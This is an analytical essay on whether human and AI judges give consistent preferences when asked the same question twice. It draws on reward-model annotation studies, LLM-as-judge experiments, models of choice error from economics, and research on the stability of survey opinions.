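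The gap between strong and slight preferences is based on even fewer comparisons. People repeated 34 of 46 "much better" judgments (73.9%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" judgments (58.6%). Strong preferences are probably more stable, but this is weak evidence for it, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points.

The reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" judgments correctly. The inequality derived earlier puts the accuracy ceiling between 74% and 85% for a retest agreement of 73.9%, so the model could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the ceiling. This range treats 73.9% as exact, but with 46 comparisons the true agreement could be anywhere from about 61% to 87%, and the ceiling anywhere from 61% to 93%.

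The ceiling is probably not far below 72.8%, though, because a model reached that accuracy on people whose answers it had not seen in training. Inconsistent labels therefore can't explain why the alternatives did much worse. An AI model that simply judged which response the user would prefer was right 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%.

### Other people who judged twice

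Consistency was much higher in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot responses in several languages. The researchers duplicated 10% of the comparisons with the two options swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. If annotators saw both versions in the same batch of work, memory could explain part of the difference from the three-day retest. The responses in each pair may also have been easier to tell apart.

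Longer gaps have produced lower figures, but on very little data. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in chatbots, annotators tried to predict the judgments that other people had made about their own conversations. One annotator happened to receive one of their own conversations, weeks after first judging it, and reproduced 60% of their choices between pairs of responses and 80.5% of their yes/no judgments. On the other six conversations, the same annotator predicted 63.6% of strangers' choices and 73.4% of their yes/no judgments, so they were no better at predicting their own choices between responses than those of strangers.

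*DRACULA* (2026) asked users which actions an AI research assistant should take, then asked them again five months later. It scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted actions that the user had chosen with the share of chosen actions that were predicted. A perfect score is 1. Users' new choices predicted their old ones with an F1 of 0.672, while GPT-5's predictions from each user's history scored 0.664.

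GPT-5 had not necessarily reached the limit of what anyone could predict. Its errors fell on different actions and different users, and it struggled with some people whose choices were stable. One user also had a good reason for changing their mind. They first approved a new way of interpreting chatbot errors, then later rejected it because they were now "interested in solutions, not new insights". A model that predicted the original choice would have been right about what that user wanted at the time.

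In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 404 people answered the same moral scenarios in at least three sessions, and their answers were less stable on the scenarios they found more difficult. The models that the researchers fitted to a person's answers were also less alike when the sessions were further apart, which suggests that some people's views were changing.

People may be more consistent when they aren't asked for a preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale, first overall, then in meaning and in form. Some pairs came up again after a delay with the responses in reverse order. Annotators gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats (67% to 79%), depending on the kind of similarity, while random answers would match 20% of the time.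 Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.58 to 0.74, compared with 0.36 for the 68% agreement in the three-day retest.

With 24 repeats, this is only a hint. A plausible reason for it is that the annotator only has to judge how similar two texts are, not whether thoroughness matters more than brevity.

A written standard probably helps raters stay consistent for the same reason. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers checked chatbot advice on nerve pain from the lower back against clinical guidelines. Their kappas for agreement with themselves ranged from 0.70 to 1.0, based on only nine clinical questions.

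Some researchers want to use repeated comparisons to monitor annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes contracts that depend on how often annotators agree with themselves, and argues that fully committed annotators should rarely contradict themselves. The three-day retest gives reason to doubt this, because participants changed 32% of their preferences even though they were judging answers to their own questions.

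### Near-duplicates in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental retests in two existing datasets by searching for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses from their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Both use scales that run to 100. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's scores.

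By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent. But the PRISM search matched prompts rather than responses. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, and only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator may have liked one response more than the other.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Four of its seven prompt pairs differ in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of the children a request is about. In a later analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues class about 106 of the judgments on these pairs as consistent because the annotator scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. These judgments are also among the 240 "inconsistent" ones.

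They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, with an average difference of 23.7 points. These figures don't fit a set of 683 pairs in which 80% differed by less than 15 points, but they do fit a much larger set in an appendix, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. If that larger set also mixes different responses to the same prompt, the 56% is weak evidence about whether people contradict themselves.

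### Forty-four changed scores

The best evidence in the paper comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The two scores were between 15 and 90 points apart, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view to report | 25 | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 |
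| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view while answering | 14 | 33.1 | Cookbook advice in reply to a request for a short story: 100 and 50 |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the response or the task | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | The annotator has a real view that is still forming | 1 | 22.0 | The chatbot agrees with a remark about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 |

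Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to exactly the same exchange, but not how often. Counting inconsistent pairs can also overstate how many people are inconsistent. The annotator who scored the same "Hello" exchange 10, 50 and 100 produces three such pairs, with differences of 40, 50 and 90.

The categories are less convincing than the cases because the researchers could not know what an annotator was thinking and had to classify each case by its content. They considered the type of prompt, whether the response was clearly good or bad, whether there were conflicting ways to judge it, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified a changed score on a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. They usually classified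 a changed score on a controversial question as a constructed preference.

All 18 cases with generic content and seven of the eight factual cases were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or writing tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the taxonomy captures a real distinction, but I don't think it can be evidence of that.

The category depended partly on content, so the pattern was close to guaranteed. Even if all 44 differences came from people clicking the wrong part of the scale, those on greetings would still count as non-attitudes, and most of those on political questions would still count as constructed preferences.

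Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are interpretations and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same. They reject inattention as the full explanation for the inconsistencies because these persist among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a check and still misread a response an hour later.

The surrounding conversation is another possible cause. PRISM participants scored each reply during a conversation, so the same words could deserve different scores in different conversations. "Yes, I think it would be best to change the topic" is considerate if the user is upset, but evasive if they have asked a serious question.

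### The same request in different words

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the prompt pairs to be the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 71% of scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. The pairs behaved quite differently:

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
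|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large differences as constructed preferences, triggered by particular words. That fits the reactor prompts, where the average fell by 15 points, although annotators may have had a reason to judge the first prompt worse, since it explicitly mentions ignoring alarms. It fits the app prompts less well. More than a fifth of annotators changed their score by over 30 points, but the average barely moved, so the increases and decreases must have roughly cancelled out. Random error would produce that pattern, while wording could produce it only if it pushed different people in opposite directions.

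Scores for the Goldman Sachs prompts probably look so consistent because almost everyone thought the prompts were harmless, and scores close to zero have little room to vary.

### Are inconsistent annotators more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

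inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of their scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores within a theme vary about as much as their scores overall. Annotators with ratios below the median scored prompts 13 points higher for harm than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive.

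However, the ratio compares scores for different prompts, so it isn't a retest. Take two invented annotators who each score five prompts about animal cruelty, from mild to severe, and five harmless prompts:

| | Animal cruelty | Harmless prompts | Average score | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 90, 90, 95, 95, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 47 | 0.01 |
| Permissive annotator | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 0.88 |

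The permissive annotator looks far less consistent, yet each annotator might repeat their own scores exactly a month later. The strict annotator scored every cruelty prompt near the top of the scale, where there is little room to vary, while the permissive one distinguished mild cases from severe ones. Dividing by the person's general variance doesn't remove this effect, because the harmless prompts keep the strict annotator's general variance high. Some of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness may therefore come from how the ratio is calculated.

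The ratio also depends more on the theme than on the person. In Ghafouri and colleagues' model, themes account for about half of the variance left after allowing for traits such as age and politics, and individual annotators account for about a tenth. They take this as a sign that inconsistency isn't confined to a few bad annotators, which seems right. A wider range of prompts in some themes than in others could also produce this pattern.

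Their most striking claim is that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the details in the appendix are less clear. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels of only the more consistent annotators reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of only the less consistent ones did so on 11. The 18.6% may be the sum of these two counts, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

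Small panels also disagree by chance. If 60% of all annotators consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time. A useful comparison would be to remove half of the annotators at random and count how many verdicts flip. If the annotators who remain after filtering are stricter, their verdicts will be stricter too, but not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

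### Do AI judges repeat themselves?

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of annotators. These judges are easy to retest because each run can start without memory of the last one. Their verdicts still vary between runs, because a model normally generates text partly at random.

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge pairs of chatbot conversations three times each. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases. On average, two of its runs therefore agreed in between 61% and 74% of cases, depending on how often it gave three different verdicts. People's 68% agreement with their own verdicts after three days is in the middle of this range, although the two studies used different tasks.

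Other tests have found somewhat higher consistency. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority, which implies that two runs would agree roughly 76% to 86% of the time. The verdict never changed on about 30% of the questions, but on 28%, more than a fifth of verdicts went against the majority. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of that year, did not keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

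Developers can make an AI judge more consistent by turning off the randomness, but this doesn't make it more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on the task of spotting factual errors in summaries, the models' accuracy against human labels fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Taking the majority of three random runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

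A judge can also repeat the same mistake every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models each scored 300 responses from GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and the other did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine human annotators, who agreed with each other unusually closely. The more consistent model was less accurate, and its scores were on average 23 points higher than the annotators'. More runs would not have corrected this, because the model made nearly the same error each time.

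## Is the inconsistency random error?

The random-error explanation makes predictions that researchers can check. If people have stable preferences and depart from them only at random, their changes of answer should be unrelated to the wording of a question or the order of the options. Averaging repeated answers, or answers to closely related questions, should reveal those preferences. Once people have forgotten their first answers, agreement with those answers should be no lower after two years than after six months.

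In the Swiss water survey, agreement was nearly the same after two years as after six months, as expected if the inconsistency is random error. But people who were indifferent and picked at random would also be just as consistent after two years, so the result doesn't favour random error over indifference.

### Three models of error

Economists have several models of random error in choices, and these models make different predictions about which answers will change. Let V_A and V_B be the values of options A and B to one person.

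In the constant-lapse model, the person knows which option is better but picks the other one with a fixed probability e, perhaps because their attention slips:

P(A) = 1 − e if V_A > V_B, and e if V_A < V_B

In the utility-difference model, the person misjudges how much better one option is:

P(A) = F((V_A − V_B)/σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the error and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If F is the logistic curve and σ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

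In the random-preference model, the person makes no mistakes but has a range of possible preferences, and a different one may apply each time:

P(A) = probability that the preference drawn on this occasion ranks A above B

Suppose a man considers a 50% chance of €100 about as good as €40 for certain. In the constant-lapse model, he picks the worse option 20% of the time. In the utility-difference model, σ is €5. In the random-preference model, the sum he considers as good as the gamble is equally likely to be any amount from €30 to €50. The table shows how often he would change his answer if he chose twice.

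| Choice | Constant lapse | Utility difference | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €41 for certain, or a 50% chance of €100 | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| €60 for certain, or a 50% chance of €100 | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| A 50% chance of €101, or a 50% chance of €100 | 32% | 50% | 0% |

The last row is the most useful for telling the models apart. A chance of €101 is obviously better than the same chance of €100, so hardly anyone would choose the €100. But the difference in value is tiny, so the utility-difference model predicts that people will choose almost at random. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same problem with two chatbot responses that are identical except for one spelling mistake. Their scores should be close, yet most annotators who notice the mistake will pick the correct version every time.

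### Choosing between the same lotteries twice

Lotteries are good for testing these models because their descriptions give every prize and its probability, which leaves little room for interpretation. Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave 355 business students 12 pairs of lotteries, then repeated one of the pairs. Of the 348 students in the reliability test, 31.6% changed their answer. Camerer calls this "distressingly close" to the 50% expected from random choice, but cites a rate of 26.5% from an experiment by Starmer and Sugden. Rates of 15% to 30% are common in experiments of this kind.

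The students' retest agreement was therefore 68%, the same as for the people who compared chatbot responses twice, three days apart. The lotteries were easier to understand than two pages of text, but Camerer had made many of the choices close. In the pairs with small prizes or losses, both lotteries had the same average payout.

Students were no more consistent if they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money, and swapping the lotteries between the left and right of the page made no difference either. That is what the noise reading predicts. The number of other pairs in between did matter, as these figures calculated from Camerer's results show:

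| Other pairs between the two presentations | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| One to three | 23 of 82 (28%) |
| Four or more | 83 of 236 (35%) |

Camerer suggests that memory is part of the reason. If so, the 35% is closer to the true rate of inconsistency than the 13%. But the 13% in the first row comes from only 30 students, so the rate there could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

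Another part of the experiment suggests that few of the changed answers were slips. After a random draw had decided which pair would count for money, 80 students were free to change their choice in that pair, and only two did. If a constant lapse rate had caused all the inconsistency, about 16 of the 80 choices (20%) would have been wrong. With money at stake, students should have corrected most of these, though some may not have looked at the pair again or may not have wanted to seem indecisive.

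Other experiments have compared the models more directly. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people the same 100 questions about pairs of lotteries on two occasions. A version of the utility-difference model is named after them. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) also asked every question twice, and included some pairs in which one lottery was obviously better. The constant-lapse model generally did badly. The utility-difference model predicted that people would choose the obviously worse lottery more often than they did, and the random-preference model could not explain why they ever chose it.

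One solution is to combine two of the models, so that people choose according to their preference at the moment but occasionally lapse. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared such combinations in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, using two samples of 46 people. Random preferences with a small lapse rate fitted best, and lapses became rarer as people gained experience.

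This counts against treating the inconsistency as random error, because in the best-fitting model most changed answers reflect slightly different preferences on the two occasions rather than mistakes in choosing. The model is equally compatible with these preferences being random departures from a stable average and with people forming a preference from whatever comes to mind, as the political scientists Zaller and Feldman proposed for survey answers. It also doesn't rule out that some people vary their choices on purpose.

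### When noise looks like a change of preference

Random error can produce patterns that look systematic. In a problem from Kahneman and Tversky (1979), 80% of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This reversal, called the common ratio effect, appears to contradict expected utility theory, in which a lottery's value is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Under that theory, dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in value between the options by four, but it doesn't change which option is better.

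With the errors of the utility-difference model, someone will choose the certain prize 73% of the time if the utility difference is 1 and σ is 1. If the difference shrinks to 0.25, they will choose the corresponding lottery only 56% of the time. Their choices move in the direction of the common ratio effect even though their preference hasn't changed.

Noise of this kind can bring the share of one person's choices that go to their preferred option close to 50%, but not below it. In a group, it can push the share for the option most people prefer below 50%. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safer option by 3 units and 40% prefer the riskier one by 20. At first, 57% of all choices will be for the safer option. When the differences are a quarter as large, people who prefer the safer option will choose it less consistently, while the others will still almost always choose the riskier one. The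 safer option's share will fall to 41%, even though nobody has changed which option they prefer.

Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six assumptions about choice errors on common ratio data, and only two held up. None of the assumptions about differences between people held up, and strong conclusions from group data depend on those assumptions. Economists therefore need to know how people differ before they can interpret group data.

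Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, tested the independence axiom individual by individual. This is the part of expected utility theory that the common ratio effect appears to violate. Under the axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, should not change which one a person prefers. Most people's departures from the axiom were too systematic to explain by adding random noise to a theory that includes it. Noise may still explain much of the switching between identical questions, but it does not explain how people's choices shift when the questions change.

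### Do voters have stable opinions?

Political scientists have debated a similar question since Converse's 1964 analysis of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlations between interviews were low, but about the same over four years as over two, which is evidence against gradual changes of mind. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and many others were answering more or less at random.

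He tested this on people who had switched sides between the first two interviews. If they were all answering at random, their second answer should not help predict their third. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, the second answer did not help predict the third.

However, people with a stable preference and some random error can pass the same test. Suppose a woman says yes to a question 80% of the time. If she changes her answer, she is as likely to go from yes to no as from no to yes. Either way, she has an 80% chance of saying yes in the third interview, so her second answer doesn't help predict her third. For yes/no questions, Converse's test can provide evidence against a lasting change of mind, but it can't distinguish people without opinions from people whose opinions the survey measures badly.

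Christopher Achen argued for bad measurement in 1975, using the same interviews. The simplest version of this kind of correction needs three rounds and assumes that the errors are unrelated and that reliability is the same each time. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃)/r₁₃

stability from round 1 to round 3 = r₁₃/reliability

Suppose answers correlate at 0.40 between neighbouring rounds and 0.38 between the first and third. Reliability is then 0.16/0.38, or 0.42, and the correlation between people's true scores in the first and third rounds is 0.38/0.42, or about 0.90, so their opinions are very stable despite their unstable answers. Achen also found high stability after correcting for error. He attributed the error mainly to vague questions, because well-informed people had nearly as much trouble with them as everyone else.

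A weakness of the correction is that it can give perfect stability even when many answers are random. In the invented group from earlier, annotators are certain about 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. The correlation between any two rounds is 0.36, so the formulas give a reliability of 0.36 and a stability of 1. The true scores are perfectly stable because the true score of someone who tosses a coin stays halfway between the options. Achen's result is therefore compatible with many people having no opinion.

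### Averaging many questions

In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. Averaging more questions made the scores more stable, until they were almost as stable as people's party loyalties. The averages also predicted votes much better than single answers did, so they were measuring something real.

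But they may not have been measuring opinions on the individual questions. Suppose the variance in each answer has three sources: a general leaning that affects every question (with share s), a stable view on that particular question (t), and whatever changes between interviews (u). The shares add up to 1, and a single answer has a retest correlation of s + t. For the average of N questions, it is:

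retest correlation = (s + t/N)/(s + (t + u)/N)

As N grows, t and u matter less, and the general leaning dominates. The table applies this to two groups. One is invented, and its members have a weak general leaning (s = 0.2) and no stable view on any particular question (t = 0). The other is based on estimates by Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), who attributed about one-seventh of the variation in Americans' opinions on prominent issues to ideology, three-sevenths to stable personal views on each issue, and three-sevenths to instability.

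| Questions averaged | Invented group | Lauderdale and colleagues' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

With 20 questions, the two groups look almost equally stable, even though nobody in the invented group has a settled view on any specific policy. Averaging can therefore make people's opinions look much more stable than any of their individual answers. Similarly, an annotator's labels over hundreds of pairs might show a consistent preference for short responses, even if the annotator's choice on most individual pairs was nearly random.

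Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) found that people mainly held stable policy views if they knew which positions go together ideologically and agreed with their own party. On many issues, only about 20% to 40% of Americans had stable views. This is hard to reconcile with Achen's explanation, since badly worded questions should also produce unstable answers from people who know a lot about politics. But knowledgeable people may find it easier to work out what a vague question means.

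### How much could inattention explain?

If carelessness caused the inconsistency, developers could fix it with clearer instructions or more careful annotators. We can roughly estimate how common carelessness is from questions with obvious answers. Someone who slips on 2% of obvious choices, and just as often on difficult ones, would change only about 4% of their answers through such slips. People rarely make obviously wrong choices between lotteries, which suggests that slips cause only a small part of the inconsistency there.

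Lapses may matter more in tedious work. In the translation experiment with deliberately damaged texts, annotators using the cheaper method failed 14% of the time to score the undamaged version higher. A 14% lapse rate on a choice between two options would change about 24% of answers between test and retest, which is a large part of the inconsistency in many retests.

Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that people who change their ratings of chatbot responses can be consistent on unambiguous items. This makes random clicking unlikely, but it doesn't rule out careless reading. Someone who skims two responses may notice that one is nonsense but miss a factual error in the other. In the utility-difference model, a skimmer has a larger σ and would change their answer mostly on close pairs, as would a careful reader with no strong preference.

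Wording effects are harder to attribute to random error. In a small additional survey by Ghafouri and colleagues with slightly reworded prompts, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to content with the same meaning. That figure alone is weak evidence of a wording effect, because some annotators would probably have changed their scores even if the wording had stayed the same. The 15-point drop in the average score for the reworded reactor prompt is better evidence, because random errors should mostly cancel out in that average.

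A developer could extend the noise model to cover such cases, for example by adding a term for each wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could account for these patterns, but object that they would make it harder to distinguish an answer that contains no information about someone's values from one that is informative only if the wording stays the same.

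## Are people indifferent or unable to rank the options?

People who rarely make mistakes may still change their answers because they have no clear reason to prefer either option. Suppose a council asks a woman whether it should restore a wood or a lake, at the same cost. In a near-tie, the projects are worth about the same to her, perhaps €50 for the wood and €51 for the lake. With imprecision, she knows each project's value only as a range, perhaps €30 to €70 for the wood and €40 to €80 for the lake. With incomparability, neither project is better, but they aren't equal either. The wood is better for quiet walks and the lake is better for her children, and she has no rate for trading one benefit against the other.

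In the near-tie, she loses at most €1 by picking the wrong project. But if she can't rank the projects, she may care a great deal about the choice and still answer differently next month.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers distinguish equality from incomparability by slightly improving one option. Suppose the council adds a bench to the plan for the wood, and the woman agrees that a wood with a bench is better than one without. If the wood and the lake were equal, the wood with the bench must be better than the lake. If she still can't choose, the wood and the lake were not equal. Philosophers disagree about what to call the relation between them. Ruth Chang argues that such options can be compared but are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

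The test rules out exact equality, but it doesn't prove that the options are incomparable. If the woman values the wood at between €30 and €70 and the bench is worth €1 to her, adding the bench moves the range to €31 to €71, which still overlaps with the range for the lake. She might also not notice the bench.

Random error makes the test harder to apply. In the utility-difference model with a typical error of €5, a €1 improvement to one of two equal options raises its choice probability only from 50% to 55%. Detecting that reliably would take several hundred repetitions. It is more practical to measure how large the improvement has to be before the person settles on one option. A few euros would suggest a near-tie, and a large sum would suggest a wide range or a real conflict between the options.

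### Changing an answer on purpose

In most retests, people don't know that a question will come back, but in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) told them. They gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries, with prizes in tokens worth five cents each. The students first saw each pair several times, spread over 40 rounds. Later, they saw seven of the pairs three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would. They were paid for one round, drawn at random from all of these.

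The pairs came in three kinds. The last two columns show the lowest and highest shares, across pairs, of students who did not choose the same lottery all three times.

| Kind of pair | Example | Repeats far apart | Repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery at least as good whatever happens | Equal chances of 17 and 18 tokens, or 17 for certain | 0–6% | 0% |
| One lottery clearly better | Equal chances of 23 and 30, or a 75% chance of 5 and a 25% chance of 31 | 0–3% | 1–6% |
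| No obvious winner ("hard") | A 75% chance of 38 and a 25% chance of 77, or equal chances of 16 and 94 | 39–51% | 33–48% |

Overall, 90% of the students changed at least one answer when the repeats were far apart, and 71% did so when the repeats were in a row. Forgetting can't explain the second figure. The students also didn't seem to think the question through again. When hard pairs were repeated in a row, they took a median of seven seconds the first time and two seconds on the repeats, about as long as it takes to move the mouse and click.

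In one of the earlier rounds for each pair, students could also pay a token to have the computer toss a coin between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who is exactly indifferent has no reason to pay for a coin toss, since they could pick either lottery for free. But 8% also paid for one on a pair with a clearly better lottery, and 4% on a pair where one lottery could not do worse than the other, so some students probably paid by mistake or out of curiosity.

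Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the students were randomising deliberately. In one model they use, a person has several ways of valuing a lottery and cautiously goes by the lowest value. Suppose lottery A is worth €10 by one standard and €4 by another, and the reverse is true of lottery B. Each lottery alone counts as €4, but a coin toss between them is worth roughly €7 by either standard. This person prefers the coin toss to both lotteries and can get it by changing answers between repeats.

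Coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who had changed their answers when the same question was repeated in a row. Of these students, 41 said they had changed answers on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. Six said they had changed their minds, and only one reported being indifferent. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

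Students may also have changed their answers because they thought they were spreading their bets, which doesn't work if only one round pays out. This explanation is less likely for the 26 Caltech students in a follow-up, who had more mathematical training and played for ten times as much, yet half of them still changed their answers to a single hard question. Being asked the same question three times may also have suggested to students that the experimenter expected variety. Finally, Agranov and Ortoleva's test assumes that preferences stay fixed while a question is repeated in a row. This fits the usual explanations for a shift, such as a change of mood or new information, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule out preferences that shift from one second to the next.

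They also reject simple indifference, because answers changed far too often for exact ties to be the explanation and because differences in estimated value explained little of the pattern. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because they estimated each student's attitude to risk from a single investment question, which 30 of the 78 students in the analysis answered by investing everything. They had also designed the hard pairs using a pilot in which people split about evenly and took a long time to decide, so these pairs unsurprisingly produced the most changes.

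*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the inconsistency and found that task difficulty did not explain it. Randomising was instead related to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. This fits incomparability better than a near-tie, because two options can be close in value without their features conflicting.

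The effect also appears outside lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 47 students to choose between $12 today with $10 in two weeks, and $3 today with $22 in two weeks. Even with three repeats in a row, 34% changed their answer. So did 42% of 57 students who chose between an equal split of money and a larger but very unequal one.

### How wide is the range?

Agranov and Ortoleva's later experiment comes close to a small-improvement test with real money. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), they offered people a 50% chance of $20 or a certain sum, which rose from row to row. In each row, people picked a number from 0 to 10 that set their chance of getting one option instead of the other. Picking 3, for example, gave them a 30% chance of that option.

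Someone who follows expected utility theory should use the in-between numbers in at most one row, where the two options are exactly equal. On average, people used them for every sum from $5.30 to $11.90. About three-quarters of people had such a range in at least two of the three questions of this kind, and only 21% never did. For 73%, the range extended above $10, the gamble's average payout, although anyone averse to risk should prefer a certain $11 outright.

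This is strong evidence that near-ties aren't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that people couldn't rank the options. They may have had a complete ranking with a mixture in first place, as in the cautious model, or they may have wanted to avoid the regret of choosing wrongly. A scale from 0 to 10 may also lead people to choose the middle. Two other experiments found little desire to randomise when people could say they were indifferent or unsure and so get an even chance of each option. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that the wording, or the lack of any mixture other than 50/50, may explain the difference.

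A more direct method is to let people say that they don't know. Cubitt, Starmer and Navarro-Martinez (2015) study "imprecision intervals", for which people compare an object with a series of sums of money. For each sum, they can say they are sure they prefer the object, sure they prefer the money, or not sure. The sums for which they are not sure make up the interval. People can report their doubts this way even if they don't like coin tosses, but they have no financial reason to report them accurately.

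Imprecision may also explain why the prices people name sometimes contradict their choices. Suppose a man values a good chance of a small prize at €6 to €9 and a small chance of a large prize at €4 to €15. He might choose the first but price it at €8 and the second at €12. Both prices are within his ranges, but together they contradict his choice. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, measured people's imprecision and found that a model of it predicted both this kind of reversal and the opposite kind. Fetene and colleagues suggest that some people in Jutland could also have changed their offers while their ranges stayed the same.

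### Certainty ratings

In the Swiss water survey, respondents rated their certainty after every choice, from 0 ("not certain at all") to 10 ("completely certain"). Brouwer and colleagues found that people were more likely to repeat a choice in the later surveys if they had been more certain of it. Slips that are equally likely on every question don't easily explain this, unless people notice their slips. Similarly, people comparing chatbot responses seemed to repeat "much better" judgments more often than "slightly better" ones.

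A low certainty rating doesn't show whether the respondent found the options nearly equal or impossible to rank, or didn't understand the question. Certainty can also grow as people get used to the tasks, even if the weights they give to each attribute don't detectably change. One person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9, so comparing ratings within a person is safer than comparing them between people.

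### Hesitation as evidence

Response times are useful because people don't have to judge their own certainty. Psychologists often describe a choice as a running tally of evidence, which starts at zero and changes from moment to moment:

new tally = old tally + α × (value of A − value of B) + random noise

Here α is a positive constant. The person chooses A when the tally reaches an upper limit and B when it reaches a lower one. If A is much better, the tally climbs quickly. If the options are nearly equal, it moves up and down with little overall trend, so the choice is slow and hard to predict.

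Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found this pattern in choices about risk, delayed payments and sharing money. Decisions took longest when the estimated values of the options were equal. In two of the experiments, people faced every problem twice, and the choices they later reversed had taken longer the first time:

| Choice | Median time if later repeated | Median time if later reversed |
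|---|---|---|
| A certain sum or a gamble | 1.40 seconds | 2.36 seconds |
| $25 now or a larger sum later | 1.17 seconds | 1.36 seconds |

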